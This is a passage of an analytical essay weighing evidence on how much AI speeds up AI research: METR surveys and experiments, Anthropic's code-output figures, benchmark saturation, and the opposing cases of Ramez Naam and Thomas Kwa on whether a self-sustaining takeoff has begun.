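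People may also report how much time AI saved on their tasks, when the relevant question is how much more value they created. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart of her data in a few minutes. Building it by hand could have taken days, but without AI she would never have built it, and its value to her may be small. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about value. They reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, much lower than the gains reported from Anthropic.

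Controlled experiments also have problems. In late 2025, METR (2026) gave newly recruited software developers tasks with and without AI, and estimated that AI reduced the time taken by about 4 per cent (interval: a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase). But the experiment may be missing the developers and tasks that gain most from AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up could be much larger and is changing the design.

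Output can be counted more easily, but its value is harder to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to infer the real gain from the code. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and every line of code needed a fixed amount of that work, output could at most double, however fast AI wrote code. An eightfold rise would mean that the other work is less of a bottleneck than this assumes, provided the extra code is as useful as the old. In a discussion of his argument, a commenter objects that his own team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

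### Delays, starting dates and partial improvements

Research that AI speeds up today improves models only after a laboratory has developed, trained and tested them. If AI's multiplier doubles every six months and research takes six months to reach a finished model, the latest scores reflect a multiplier half as large as the current one. Measuring unreleased models shortens this delay but doesn't remove it. Estimates based on finished models may therefore understate how much AI is helping now, while today's surveys will overstate how much it contributed to those models.

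The estimated speed-up also depends on where the forecaster divides the record. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it estimated that its index had risen 1.9 times as fast since Claude Opus 4.5 as before it. The figure was 4.3 times when the record was divided at Opus 4.6 instead. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the two models came out less than three months apart. Todd concluded that spring that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. METR's data cover more models and a longer period, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate to any based on a single release.

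Individual benchmarks can fail to show an acceleration once models saturate them, which is why Anthropic lost confidence in its August assessment. An index such as the ECI partly avoids this by adding harder tests. But laboratories get better at whatever they can measure. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will speed up easily checked work, such as optimising code, before it helps with major breakthroughs. The feedback loop depends only on the capabilities that improve algorithms, so those could accelerate while AI's usefulness elsewhere improved at the old rate.

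Cunningham and colleagues also describe temporary "growth spurts", in which AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two procedures each account for half the compute a model needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that procedure ten times as efficient in one year would reduce total compute by 45 per cent, a large gain. But even a perfect version would reduce it by only 50 per cent, so little is left to gain the next year. With only a year of data, a spurt like this would look the same as a lasting acceleration.

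### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, but no runaway explosion without a conceptual breakthrough.

Much of Naam's evidence concerns how little research AI can do alone. OpenAI's internal data show its models completing, without human help, 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The models could handle tasks of about 15 minutes with an 80 per cent success rate, and the July result was similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026. On METR's coding benchmark, Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on three-hour tasks. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but thinks the gap is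 too wide for that to explain all of it.

A calculation with Cunningham and colleagues' figures gives a similar range. They cite estimates which imply that a model one ECI point better is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old one. Laboratories don't publish the share of their research budgets that they spend on running AI researchers. If it is 10 per cent, a one-point improvement adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. The loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to reach the 15 per cent threshold. On these assumptions, a laboratory with an r of one would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI before progress could sustain itself.

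METR's assessment is the best reply to Naam. If his measure of strength is the same as Cunningham and colleagues', a loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger would speed up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. METR's central estimate implies that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 67 per cent faster, although the bottom of its range fits Naam's figure. His evidence about autonomy matters less if AI assists people who remain in charge, which is how Anthropic's researchers mostly work. A flat success rate could mean that researchers hand over harder tasks as models improve, even when the tasks take a person the same amount of time.

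The calculation from budgets has a weakness too, because it assumes that enough copies of an old model can replace a better one.

### Kwa's case that takeoff may have begun

At the start of 2026, Kwa argued that nobody could rule out that a takeoff had already started. His argument requires only that AI was doubling the leading laboratory's rate of progress and that r was about 1.6. With these values, Forethought's takeoff model projects that the laboratory's AI would add the equivalent of almost a thousand times its software engineering labour within 12 months, and a million times within 19 months, by August 2027. A millionfold increase would amount to about six years of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024.

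METR's assessment has made the first of these assumptions more plausible than it was when Kwa wrote. His evidence then was mostly anecdotal, including a colleague whose best days seemed 30 times as productive. METR staff later reduced that figure to about 10.

The value of r is the bigger problem. Kwa's r of 1.6 already allows for a fixed stock of compute, whereas the 1.6 in the table above treats labour as the only input. With a labour share of one third, his value would require an r of 4.8 before the correction for compute. He points out that 1.6 is well within the uncertainty of most of Epoch AI's estimates. That makes it reasonable not to exclude 1.6, but it is only a weak reason to expect it.

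The most persuasive reply to Kwa came from a commenter who noted that the takeoff model starts from full automation. While people still do essential parts of the work, better software may add much less research labour than the model assumes, so an r above one is not enough for an explosion. Kwa thinks the model is general enough to cover the periods before and after full automation. But even with an r of 1.6, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how much AI helps puts the feedback loop just below the threshold for an explosion.

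His scenario is specific enough to test, since it would require research labour to have grown almost a thousandfold by about January 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at twelvefold, and such self-reports probably exaggerate.
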